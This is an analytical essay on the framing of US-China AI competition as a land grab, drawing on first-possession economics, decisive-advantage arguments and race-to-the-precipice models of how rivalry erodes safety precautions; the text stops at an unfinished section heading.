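# AI as a land grab between nations, and what that picture implies for an AI race

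## The claim that AI is a prize for nations to seize

Politicians, executives and commentators often describe leadership in artificial intelligence (AI) as a prize that one country will take and all the others will lose. On September 13, 2026, US President Donald Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins." A reporter had asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or accept regulation, a day after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown. According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. He said the government could put up "guardrails" but named none, and he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" that he did not identify. He also argued that winning would itself help with the risks, which would make the risks a reason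 to go faster.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, took a similar position to Trump's that weekend. He wanted some safety measures, provided that the country did not lose its edge over China, and he said that losing it would be a national security threat.

### Four claims

The land grab framing is the view that AI leadership is an unclaimed, limited resource which whoever arrives first will hold and others will lose. People use the phrase loosely, and it has no agreed founding text. Many writers who hold the view never mention land at all and speak of a race, an arms race or a cold war. Spelled out, it amounts to four claims:

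1. The prize is limited, so what one country holds, another cannot have.
2. The first to arrive keeps it.
3. Latecomers find themselves shut out, or live on whatever terms the holder offers.
4. Waiting is therefore costly.

The first claim makes the contest zero-sum, so one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Trump came close to saying this at a White House event on September 29, when he told his audience that this race would have no second place, according to *Trump: The US and China Are Vying for Leadership in AI* (2026, in Chinese), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Anna Bilyk, writing for Vision of Humanity, a site of the Institute for Economics and Peace, compares AI to steel, which determined industrial might in the 19th century, and oil, which shaped power in the 20th. She writes that the major powers increasingly see AI as the strategic resource of the 21st.

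Official documents from both countries contain versions of the second claim. China's cabinet, the State Council, opened its 2017 AI plan with the aim of building a "first-mover advantage" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). The US government's web page *AI Action Plan* ties possession more to size than to timing: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards" and gain the economic and security benefits. On shutting others out, the official summary of the same policy, *America's AI Action Plan*, calls for the United States to turn its current advantage into "an enduring global alliance" while stopping adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation.

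The fourth claim is a conclusion that depends on the other three. Farmland fits those three well, because two families cannot plough the same field and a fence keeps the second family off. AI fits them less obviously, because a trained AI system is physically a very large file, and a second user does not take it away from the first. Anyone who defends the framing therefore has to say what is scarce, if not the technology itself. Candidates include customers, technical standards, advanced chips and military superiority, which differ a good deal in how scarce they are and how long a leader could hold them.

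American policy does not entirely fit the picture either. The summary of the US plan states that "it is the uses of technology that create economic growth", and it has headings on exporting American AI to allies and on encouraging developers to publish their systems for anyone to use. Settlers in a land grab would keep what they claimed rather than share it. The measures make more sense if the US wants to be the supplier, with other countries building on American systems and standards. But a supplier's hold is weaker than a landowner's, since customers can leave.

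### Race, arms race, land grab, competition

The meaning of "AI race" was still in question in October 2026, when an analysis was published under the title *What is the "AI race" anyway?* (GZERO Media, 2026). This is partly because "race" covers several kinds of contest, and a sensible player would behave differently in each.

A race has a finish line, and the order in which competitors reach it decides the result. In the space race between the United States and the Soviet Union, the finish lines included reaching orbit and landing on the moon. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Max Scott, a former US diplomat who later worked on responsible AI at Microsoft, doubts that AI has any. The usual candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to learn many different kinds of task and perform them about as well as a person does. Researchers have no agreed definition of AGI, and Scott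 thinks it may come about gradually. That is a fair objection to anyone who promises a winner on a given date, but even without a clear threshold, arriving first would still matter if it gave a country a lead that others could not close.

An arms race can continue without a finish line because each side arms in response to the other, and both can end up poorer without being any safer. Some of the competition over AI is literally about arms. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) reports that the Maven Smart System, US military software running Anthropic's Claude model, helped planners select over 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026. But the label has spread well beyond weapons. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviews the academic and policy literature and finds that the cold war framing comes largely from securitisation, the habit among officials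 and policy commentators of treating AI primarily as a matter of national security. Bilyk points out that governments financed most of the original Cold War, whereas today's AI competition relies heavily on private investment, so companies with investors to satisfy would presumably keep building even if neither government feared the other.

In a land grab, the contestants claim something that nobody yet owns. They don't have to threaten each other or head for the same spot. Each takes what is free before someone else does, until nothing is left. Rules about ownership can restrain or prevent the contest. For example, the UN Outer Space Treaty of 1967 declared space the "province of all mankind", but Scott Pace, who directed the US National Space Council under Trump, has insisted that space is not a "global commons". Max Scott sees the same attitude as Pace's in American talk about AI.

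Ordinary economic competition is not zero-sum in the strict sense, because a customer lost this year may come back next year and buyers gain from the rivalry. Much of the AI business looks like this. OpenAI sells ChatGPT Plus for $20 a month. Bilyk notes that the Chinese companies Baidu and ByteDance give consumers free access and earn their money from advertising and services to businesses.

What a government should do depends on which of these contests it is in. If it is in a race with a finish line and a prize, there is a strong case for speed. Two countries in an arms race can both gain from agreed limits. A land grab calls for rules of ownership or a division of the territory, and ordinary competition calls for little beyond trade and antitrust law. AI probably involves some of each. Military systems look most like an arms race, technical standards like a land grab, and chatbot subscriptions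 like any other consumer market. A speaker who switches between these contests mid-argument can make a question about market share seem as urgent as a war.

### The contestants and their tools

The main rivals are the US and Chinese governments, but private companies build the leading AI systems. In the US, these companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and Nvidia designs the chips. In China, the companies most often named are DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. The companies have their own interest in how people describe the contest. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the story of a US-China arms race a critical asset for American AI firms, because it brings them government patronage and lets them present demands for accountability as harmful to the nation. This interest is a reason to check the story when a company tells it, though not evidence that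 the story is false.

These companies compete to build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A model is a program whose behavior depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers adjust by training it on large amounts of text, images and code. Training a model and running it for millions of users both take a great deal of compute, or processing power. Most of that power comes from specialized chips in data centers.

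Compute is the part of the contest that a government can most easily keep from rivals. It does so through export controls, which limit sales abroad, here mainly of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In November 2026 the best chip China could buy under a US license was Nvidia's H200, from the company's second tier, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

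It is harder to keep others from using or copying a model. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone with the hardware can run and alter. Developers cannot undo such a release. Even when the weights are secret, a model's answers reveal something about it. In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to another model, usually a stronger one, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer doesn't need access to the original model's weights.

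In an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, Späth argues that the contest really is "first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. But Späth also describes a "rubber-band dynamic", in which open models have consistently closed the gap to the frontier within months. If that continues, it is unclear what the winner would keep. Späth says it may not continue, because the outcome depends on a struggle between firms that want to protect their best models and others that want to reproduce them more cheaply.

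Every other country depends to some degree on the two leaders, the US and China. Chatham House, the London policy institute, observes that the usual picture of a US-China race leaves other countries little agency, except perhaps in some specialized niches. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complains that they have little say in how anyone builds, tests or governs AI. Over 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026), but only a handful have put money into dedicated national compute. Späth thinks full independence is out of reach for practically all countries other than the leaders, because one or two suppliers control several of the layers that AI rests on. In his view, their real choice is between forms of "managed dependency".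 Many combine foreign and domestic technology. According to Bilyk, France, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore buy computing power and tools from the leaders while developing their own models. Countries in that position are customers who worry about price and continued supply, so "shut out" is too strong a description of them, at least so far.

### From the 2017 plan to the summits of 2026

According to Bilyk, talk of an AI cold war spread after China's State Council released its AI plan on July 20, 2017. Under the plan, China would keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's primary AI innovation center by 2030, with a core AI industry worth over 1 trillion yuan. The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wrote that the major developed countries were already trying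 to seize the initiative. It also acknowledged China's weaknesses, including in high-end chips and a lack of major original results in basic theory. But it endorsed open-source sharing and participation in global research, which fit poorly with the picture of a land grab. Overall, the plan resembles a program for catching up at least as much as a plan to lock others out.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models of the time. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, so the release cast doubt on the assumption that the American lead was large and that controls would preserve it. On July 23, 2025, the Trump White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) under the heading "Winning the Race". In a statement at the front of the plan, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological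 dominance" a national security imperative. The plan contains over 90 federal policy actions. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

In 2026 Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI at a series of summits while their governments kept competing over it. They agreed in Washington in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Three days after the two governments announced the agreement, Trump said the race would have no second place. He and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, with another meeting due in mid-December.

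### What is in dispute

Whether the four claims describe AI correctly is partly a question of economics, since the first to claim some resources gains an advantage, while rushing to claim others mostly does harm. If the prize is real, another question is how competing for it affects the competitors' caution. The United States and China may also want different prizes, since one could be chasing the most capable models while the other puts AI to work in its factories. The remaining questions are whether talk of a race has led to weaker rules and rushed releases, and whether rivals who distrust each other can hold back together.

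Several of these disputes involve intellectual property, and "lax" rules on it can mean two different things. The first is letting AI companies train their models on books, articles and pictures without asking or paying the creators. AI companies want to do this, and some argue that a country which requires permission will fall behind one that does not. The second is letting a company distill a competitor's model, or copy it in some other way, and so avoid much of the cost of the original. A company can want loose rules in the first case and strict rules in the second. So can a government that sees AI as a land grab, since free use of its own authors' work helps it claim ground and a foreign copy of its best model takes ground away.

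## When it pays to claim something first, and whether AI is like that

Economists have long studied what happens when an unowned resource goes to whoever claims it first, a rule lawyers call first possession. The rule applies to wild game and patents, and for much of American history it applied to farmland. *Original Assignment of Private Property* (Bouckaert, 1999) recounts that the Homestead Act of 1862 let a family claim 160 acres for about 10 dollars and own them after living there for five years. Much of the research on such rules concerns one problem, which is that people tend to arrive too early because they are afraid of arriving late.

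### How a rush destroys value

The argument was first made about inventions. *Optimal timing of innovations* (Barzel, 1968) showed that competing inventors will start a project before it is worth doing, because only the first to finish gets the reward. *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* (Haddock, 1986) applied the same model to land with few changes. *Property Rights and Property Law* (Lueck and Miceli, 2004) gives a version simple enough to work through with numbers.

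Suppose a plot of land could yield a rent of 1 this year, and the rent grows by 3% a year as more people move to the region. The interest rate is 5%. Settling the land costs 100, regardless of when it is settled.

Nobody should settle at once, since the 100 it takes to settle would earn 5 a year in the bank and the land would yield only 1. An owner with a secure title can wait. Each year of waiting earns 5 in interest and gives up that year's rent, so the owner waits until the rent reaches 5, in about year 54. With rent growing at 3% a year, the land is then worth 5 ÷ (0.05 − 0.03) = 250. After paying 100 to settle, the owner is 150 ahead, which is worth about 10 today.

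If nobody owns the land and the first settler gets it forever, waiting until year 54 no longer works, because somebody else would come in year 53 to get nearly the same profit. A third person would come in year 52 to beat the second, and so on. This stops only when the land is worth no more than the cost of settling it. That happens in about year 23, when the rent reaches 2 and the land is worth 2 ÷ 0.02 = 100, which is what the winner pays to settle it. For the next three decades the farm yields less than the 5 a year that the money would have earned elsewhere, and these losses cancel the later gains. The land is unharmed and still farmed, but its whole net value of 10 is gone. Economists call this rent dissipation, the loss of a resource's value through the cost of rushing to claim it.

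The loss shrinks if the claimants have unequal costs. A rival who would have to spend 150 to settle the same land stays away until the rent reaches 3, in about year 37. The settler with lower costs can wait until just before then, and keeps about 8 of the 10. The loss also shrinks if the winner can't keep the land forever. If the title expires after 50 years, a claim doesn't pay until about year 38. The settler still makes nothing overall, but about 8.5 is left for whoever uses the land afterwards, if they don't waste it in a rush of their own. Haddock explains the time limit on patents as a way to weaken the rush by shortening the reward.

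| Situation | Rent at settlement | Year of settlement | Net value in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner with a secure title | 5 | 54 | 10.3 |
| Open race between equals, permanent title | 2 | 23 | 0 |
| Open race, nearest rival must pay 150 | 3 | 37 | 8.0 |
| Open race between equals, 50-year title | 3.2 | 38 | 8.5 |

Real settlers behaved somewhat like this. *Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes* draws on over 73,000 homestead claims from five land rushes and one lottery. Settlers raced faster where the land was better or racing was cheaper, as they would if they were spending the land's value on speed. Anderson and Hill (1990), in *The Race for Property Rights*, criticized homesteading as a whole for causing wasteful races. Other economists think the waste was small in homesteading, patents and mining, so the total loss in the example is an extreme case. There is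 less evidence from technology. Lueck and Miceli mention one study, Lerner (1997), which found signs of racing among American disk drive makers.

A government can prevent a rush on its own territory. Lueck (1995), in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law*, finds that the law tends to assign ownership when the claimants differ most, which leaves little to race for. A government can also claim everything itself and hold an auction, as the United States more or less does with minerals on its continental shelf. Nobody has the authority to run such an auction between countries. Haddock remarks in a footnote that governments will then compete with each other for the title, and the waste shifts from private claimants to governments.

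A government may even want the rush. Allen and Leonard (2024), in *Late Homesteading*, describe how early settlement helped the United States hold its western lands against the Confederacy and foreign powers. After about 1900, settlement instead helped make permanent the government's legally doubtful seizure of land from Native tribes. In both periods, the government gained a benefit from settlement that wasn't part of the settlers' own profits. This is probably the best economic defense of a national rush, and it works if being there first keeps a rival out.

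### Which parts of AI a country can hold

Land is worth grabbing because the supply is limited, an owner can keep others off it, and possession lasts. AI involves several resources, and some meet these conditions much better than others.

Claiming chips first helps in the short run, because factories can make only so many advanced chips in a year, and a chip that is busy training one company's model can't train another's. But chips are a poor thing to hoard. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of competition between AI companies, assumes that compute doubles every six months. If the world's supply grew at that rate, a country that owned every chip today and got none of the new ones would have a sixteenth of the total in two years. The ability to make chips is a much longer-lasting advantage, because it depends on factories, specialized machines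 and experienced engineers, which take many years to assemble. Export controls that target this ability can therefore have a lasting effect.

Power and sites are the part of AI most like land. A data center needs a large plot with a strong grid connection, and a company that has one can keep it for decades. Companies in the same region compete for a limited number of these plots, but countries mostly don't, since a data center in Virginia uses no electricity that China could have had. Each government can build power stations at home, limited mainly by its own permits, money and grid. American and Chinese companies could want the same sites in a third country with cheap energy, but that is a small part of the contest.

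Good researchers are scarce, and most work for one employer at a time, but the employer buys only their work. Lueck distinguishes between owning a stock and owning a flow from it. In the usual example, a hunter owns the pheasants he shoots but not the pheasant population. AI companies are in a similar position, because their researchers can leave and take what they know with them, and universities train more. A country has a somewhat firmer hold on researchers than a company does, because moving abroad is harder than moving to another company nearby.

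Customers are easy to lose as long as one chatbot does much the same job as another. Standards last longer, because changing is expensive once thousands of programmers have written software for one kind of chip, or a hospital has arranged its records around one supplier's system. Each new user also makes the standard more useful to the others, so arriving early helps. Even so, the owner of a successful standard usually earns income from latecomers rather than shutting them out, and a country as large as China or the United States can adopt a different standard at home.

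Algorithms fit the land-grab picture worst. An algorithm is a method and, like a finished model, doesn't run out when a second company uses it. Developers can keep an algorithm secret for a while, but staff change jobs, some publish, and rivals learn something just from hearing that a thing is possible. A finished model is easier to protect, though rivals may still steal its weights or distill it. Algorithms seem to have low appropriability, the economists' term for how much of an invention's value its maker can keep from imitators.

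Gan considers the extreme case in which every company publishes its findings about capabilities immediately. None could then get ahead, and there would be no contest left. As Gan acknowledges, companies actually publish late and leave things out, so whoever makes a discovery keeps some advantage.

The assets a country can hold, then, are mostly industrial: chip factories, power stations, data centers and some standards. The models themselves spread. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma's report for the research organization RAND, examines how a temporary lead could become economic dominance. An article about the report, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, describes a leader and a follower who compete in AI capabilities, in the use of AI across the economy and in computing infrastructure. It cites DeepSeek as a warning against judging by capabilities alone, because a more efficient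 method can close that gap without closing the other two. A country could have a model as good as the leader's but too few chips to run it for its own industries. That would be a serious handicap, but the country could still build more data centers, whereas settlers who arrived late in Oklahoma could not create more land.

On this account, AI resembles land that its first claimant keeps only briefly. A lead of several months is worth having, but it would not justify much of a rush unless the leader could use that time to make its possession permanent.

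### How a small lead could become permanent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed this possibility in 2014 under the name "decisive strategic advantage". The term means that one actor has a technological edge "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief in such a prize the dominance doctrine. In this view, AI systems become able to do most AI research themselves. Progress then accelerates because it no longer has to wait for human researchers, and a developer who reached this point slightly ahead is soon far ahead. The leader uses its AI to design new weapons and defenses, possibly good enough to neutralize an enemy's nuclear missiles, and then forces everyone else to stop. For the doctrine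 to hold, the leader must also be able to control its AI, which many researchers doubt.

Some of the people Amadori and colleagues quote think a very small lead could be enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, finds it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Dan Hendrycks and coauthors write that a country with sole possession of superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs".

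A small lead could become a huge one if growth rates keep rising. If two countries grow at the same steady percentage, the one behind stays at the same fraction of the leader's level. Suppose instead that the leader's capability equals 100 divided by the number of years left until some date, and the follower does everything exactly one year later. Ten years before the date, the leader is at 10 and the follower at 9.1. With one year left, they are at 100 and 50. With five weeks left, they are at about 1,000 and 91. The follower is still one year behind, but it has gone from 91% of the leader's level to 9%.

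Gan's model contains a milder version of this. It covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering work in machine learning to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three, so a company three months behind would be only halfway when the leader finished. Gan took the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents the numbers as a scenario rather than as measurements.

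Such a lead might be decisive even without weapons. Forethought, a research organization, concludes that the leading country could end up producing over 99% of the world's output if growth accelerated for long enough, but only if it tried hard to. In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one participant thought that keeping the technology from spreading would take a large, coordinated effort. Another disagreed because leaks and spying happen at human speed, so if one country were progressing at 100 times the normal rate, its rivals would not become 100 times better at copying.

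That is a good answer to anyone who assumes that imitation always catches up, but the arithmetic doesn't make the lead permanent. Growth can't accelerate forever. If both countries run into the same physical limits, the follower reaches them a year after the leader, unless the leader has acted in the meantime to prevent it.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects doubts about whether the first country to build superintelligence could gain a decisive and lasting advantage. Brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production before an army can use them. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect espionage to make any advantage brief.

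None of this rules out a decisive advantage, but nobody has observed one, so the disagreement is mostly about forecasts. One forecast is specific enough to check. According to the news site TechCrunch, Anthropic told investors in a pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The end of 2026 is early to judge that forecast, but Späth's observation that open models keep closing the gap within months counts against it so far.

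### Electricity, cars and the atomic bomb

Most important inventions have had no national winner. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander goes through electricity, cars and computers. Thomas Edison, Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich, and Mannheim and Detroit still make cars. But the balance of power stayed about the same, and every developed country now has all three technologies. The early computing pioneers were British and American, yet chip manufacturing is now centered in Taiwan.

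Nuclear weapons are Alexander's counterexample, because a country either has them or it doesn't. A country can build a slightly worse stealth bomber, but not a slightly worse atomic bomb that destroys half a city. Alexander thinks AI is usually like the bomber, because a country two years behind has somewhat worse AI and can catch up by stealing the technology. AI would be like the bomb only in a fast takeoff, where a system improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead becomes overwhelming overnight.

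Alexander also accuses many people of inconsistently describing AI as just another technology when someone raises its dangers and as a race the country must win when someone proposes a delay. The charge is fair against anyone who does both. It doesn't apply to believers in the dominance doctrine, who expect the fast takeoff and can agree with nearly everything Alexander says about electricity.

The evidence has also changed since Alexander wrote, before GPT-5 was released. Rendall and colleagues think the work AI coding agents now do for AI developers may be an early stage of self-reinforcing progress. Alexander's remaining doubt is that if research needs a lot of compute, smarter AI can't speed it up without limit. Gan similarly assumes that four times as much research compute only doubles the pace. Rivals would have time to notice and respond to a takeoff that lasted 18 months, but not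 to one that happened overnight.

The advantage of being first can fall anywhere between the cases of electricity and the bomb. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) represents it as a number from 0, where being first brings no advantage, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The higher the number, the less sense it makes to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that, much as with land, waiting is worth less when almost all of the prize goes to the winner, and that an agreement to share the prize restores the value of waiting. The case for hurrying depends on the size of the winner's advantage, but politicians who speak of winning AI rarely say how large they think it is.

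### What the winner would do next

Suppose one country reaches the goal of an AI race a year or two before its rivals. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, asks in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* what that country would do with its lead. Its rivals would now know the goal was achievable, would keep learning how to reach it, and would have every reason to hurry.

Gwern writes that the leader could sabotage rival programs by hacking, persuade the United Nations to ban them and then bomb them, license its technology to its rivals to buy them off, or enjoy a year of rapid growth until they caught up. Gwern expects governments to avoid the drastic options and settle for an easier stopgap, in which case it is hard to see what winning would achieve. The United States had this problem after 1945. Gwern writes that John von Neumann's proposal to attack Moscow might have preserved the American nuclear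 monopoly, but it was never going to happen. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Aschenbrenner's answer is that the United States would offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept rules against its spread. Amodei has described a related hope, that democracies could turn superior AI into a "durable advantage". Both go further than simply asking the AI for ideas, a plan Gwern calls unserious. But Aschenbrenner's deal works only if China believes that it has lost and does not attack while it still can. He mentions this danger too. Amadori and colleagues note that people who favor this approach generally don't confidently predict that the American side would win. The economic route that Forethought describes avoids a confrontation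 in theory, but it sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force.

The comparison with land is weakest on enforcement. The first homesteader on a piece of land could rely on the land office and the courts to protect the claim. As Haddock points out, first possession requires an authority strong enough to enforce it, and where there is none, land goes to the mightiest. The Normans knew that the Saxons had been in England before them and conquered it anyway. No authority stands above the United States and China, so whichever of them won the AI race would have to enforce its own claim against a nuclear power. A full estimate of the prize has to subtract the cost of enforcement.

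### Inventing a technology and putting it to use

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions whether inventing a technology first makes a country powerful. In the 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding compares two explanations of how industrial revolutions changed the ranking of nations. The usual explanation is that a country dominates a new industry, such as cotton or chemicals, and profits from its monopoly while the rest catch up. Ding instead attributes a country's rise to how widely it spreads a general-purpose technology, one that is useful in almost every industry, such as electricity. On this account, the gains take decades to arrive and go to the country that adapts the most workplaces to the technology.

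Ding tests these explanations on three periods. In the first industrial revolution, Britain pulled ahead, although France had excellent scientists and elite engineers. Britain had many more ordinary mechanics who could install and adapt machines. In the late 19th century, Germany led the world in chemicals, which should have made it the main winner under the usual explanation. The United States did better because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across its manufacturing and trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. In the late 20th century, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake them. It didn't, which Ding attributes to American businesses adopting computers more widely, helped by a larger supply of people trained in software.

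If AI follows this pattern, a country gains less from having the best model in a given month than from having engineers who can get a good model working in hospitals, factories and offices. A rival could do the same without taking anything from that country. Rushing to be first would be a poor use of money, much like settling the land in year 23.

Three cases are not many, and these countries differed in more than their engineers. Ding is also explaining economic growth over several decades, so the evidence is of little use for judging a military advantage that lasts a year and is used at once. A more basic objection is that all three technologies needed people to spread them. Mechanics had to learn the machines, and factory owners had to rebuild their factories around electric motors. An AI that could do the work of those mechanics and engineers might install itself far more quickly. That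 is easiest to imagine in software, where there is nothing physical to rebuild. Anyone building a power station or a shipyard would still have to wait for concrete and steel.

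## How a contest makes competitors less careful

Settlers in a land rush lose money by arriving too early, but a developer who hurries to build AI may also skip safety work. Testing a model, finding out why it misbehaves and correcting it take time and compute, so a competitor who leaves some of that out can finish sooner. If this leads to an accident that harms everyone, the harm far exceeds the value of the prize.

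Speed can reduce safety even if no developer decides to skip safety work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives the example of AI systems that help with safety research. If progress goes twice as fast, each generation of systems has half as long to do that research before a more capable one replaces it. Developers then reach each level of capability knowing less about how to control systems at that level.

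### Racing to the precipice

Much of the later work on this problem builds on a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which it can't change, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

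A team values its own success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e stands for enmity, which is how much worse the team considers a rival's safe success than its own. If e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by Δ = 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. The leader would like to take every precaution, but the second team could then win with a safety level just under 0.8. Winning that way is worth almost 0.8 to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.5. The leader therefore has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead, the second team cuts further in response, and the cycle repeats.

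The teams stop cutting safety when the leader's safety level reaches 0.4. To win, the second team would have to go below 0.2, which makes winning worth less than 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40% chance of getting 0.5, which is worth exactly 0.2. The second team therefore gives up, and the leader builds an AI with a 60% chance of disaster.

In general, the second team compares s − Δ, the value of undercutting a leader at safety level s, with s(1 − e), the value of letting the leader win. Undercutting pays if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it picks the highest level at which the second team gives up:

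s = min(1, Δ/e)

The risk of disaster is 1 minus this number.

| Leader's advantage | Risk at e = 1 | Risk at e = 0.5 | Risk at e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ = 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Δ = 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| Δ = 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages come from a scale on which a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Nobody knows where a real company would fall on that scale, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The useful result is that only the ratio of Δ to e matters, so doubling the lead does as much good as halving the enmity.

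Rendall and colleagues report that Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a healthy lead partly because it could then use some of that lead for safety. In the model, this argument for racing holds, provided the lead is large enough and the rival can't shrink it by copying.

Armstrong and his coauthors give every team the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the second team's. The leader can always win while being safer than its rival, so its own enmity doesn't affect the result. If the United States is ahead, American caution depends on how bad China's leaders think an American victory would be. A policy that widens the lead in a way that frightens China could therefore raise China's enmity enough to leave the ratio no better than before.

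### What zero-sum thinking does to the risk

In the land grab framing, e is 1 or close to it, because a country that gets nothing from a rival's safe victory is no better off than after a disaster. In the table, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 then faces an 80% risk, whereas it could be completely safe if its rival were less hostile.

Even at e = 1 the game isn't strictly zero-sum, because a disaster destroys the prize for everyone. But a team that expects to lose everything has no selfish reason to care whether a disaster happens.

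People have disagreed widely about how large e should be. When the physicist Arthur Compton discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere, he said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, according to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). That view puts e below 1. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" puts it above 1, a range that Armstrong and colleagues leave out of their model.

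Katzke and Futerman give an example of how e = 1 changes an otherwise sensible decision. Suppose the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, it builds, because 10 is less than 20. Now suppose the technology and the odds are the same, but the government considers Chinese dominance a quarter as bad as losing control and expects China to keep control of its system. The 20% then counts for only 5%, so waiting is the better choice.

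### More teams and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens with more than two teams, and when teams know less about each other. Each team's capability is now a random number between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters a lot and cutting corners gains little. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these risks:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
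| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team has less reason to be careful when it has more rivals. Cutting precautions adds risk only if the team wins, which happens half the time with two equal teams and a fifth of the time with five. But more teams can lower the risk when each knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from about 5% to 4%.

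"Racing to the Precipice", a 2013 paper, reached the surprising result that teams can become less careful when they know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions. Teams that know nothing about where they stand have neither reason. The paper described AI research at the time as close to that state, because nobody knew which approach would work. Developers now publish test scores with most new models, which has probably moved the field toward the state where teams know each other's capabilities.

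Secrecy is not necessarily safe. At low μ and low enmity, teams that know everything can be safer than teams that know only their own capability. At μ = 0.5 and e = 0.2, the risk is 35% for the first and 72% for the second. *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes that a country that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. Gan summarizes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. Ignorance helps only when it is complete and mutual, which is unlikely to last between governments with spy agencies.

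### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

A competitor has two selfish reasons to go too fast. It wants to win, and it bears only part of the harm if something goes wrong. Even a company with no interest in beating anyone could be reckless because others would share the harm, much as a factory pollutes a river that other people drink from.

Gan tries to estimate how much of the risk comes from the contest itself. In Gan's 18-month scenario, three racing AI companies face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limited their research to the pace that was best for them jointly, the same progress would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. The contest accounts for 65% of the difference in risk, averaged over two methods of calculation. If the risk from racing is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share is 44%.

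Gan fixes the racing speed in advance and then calculates how strong the contest must be to produce it, so the split isn't evidence about real companies. But the split does suggest that a safety rule that doesn't change the prize would miss a large part of the problem.

### When the laggard is the dangerous one

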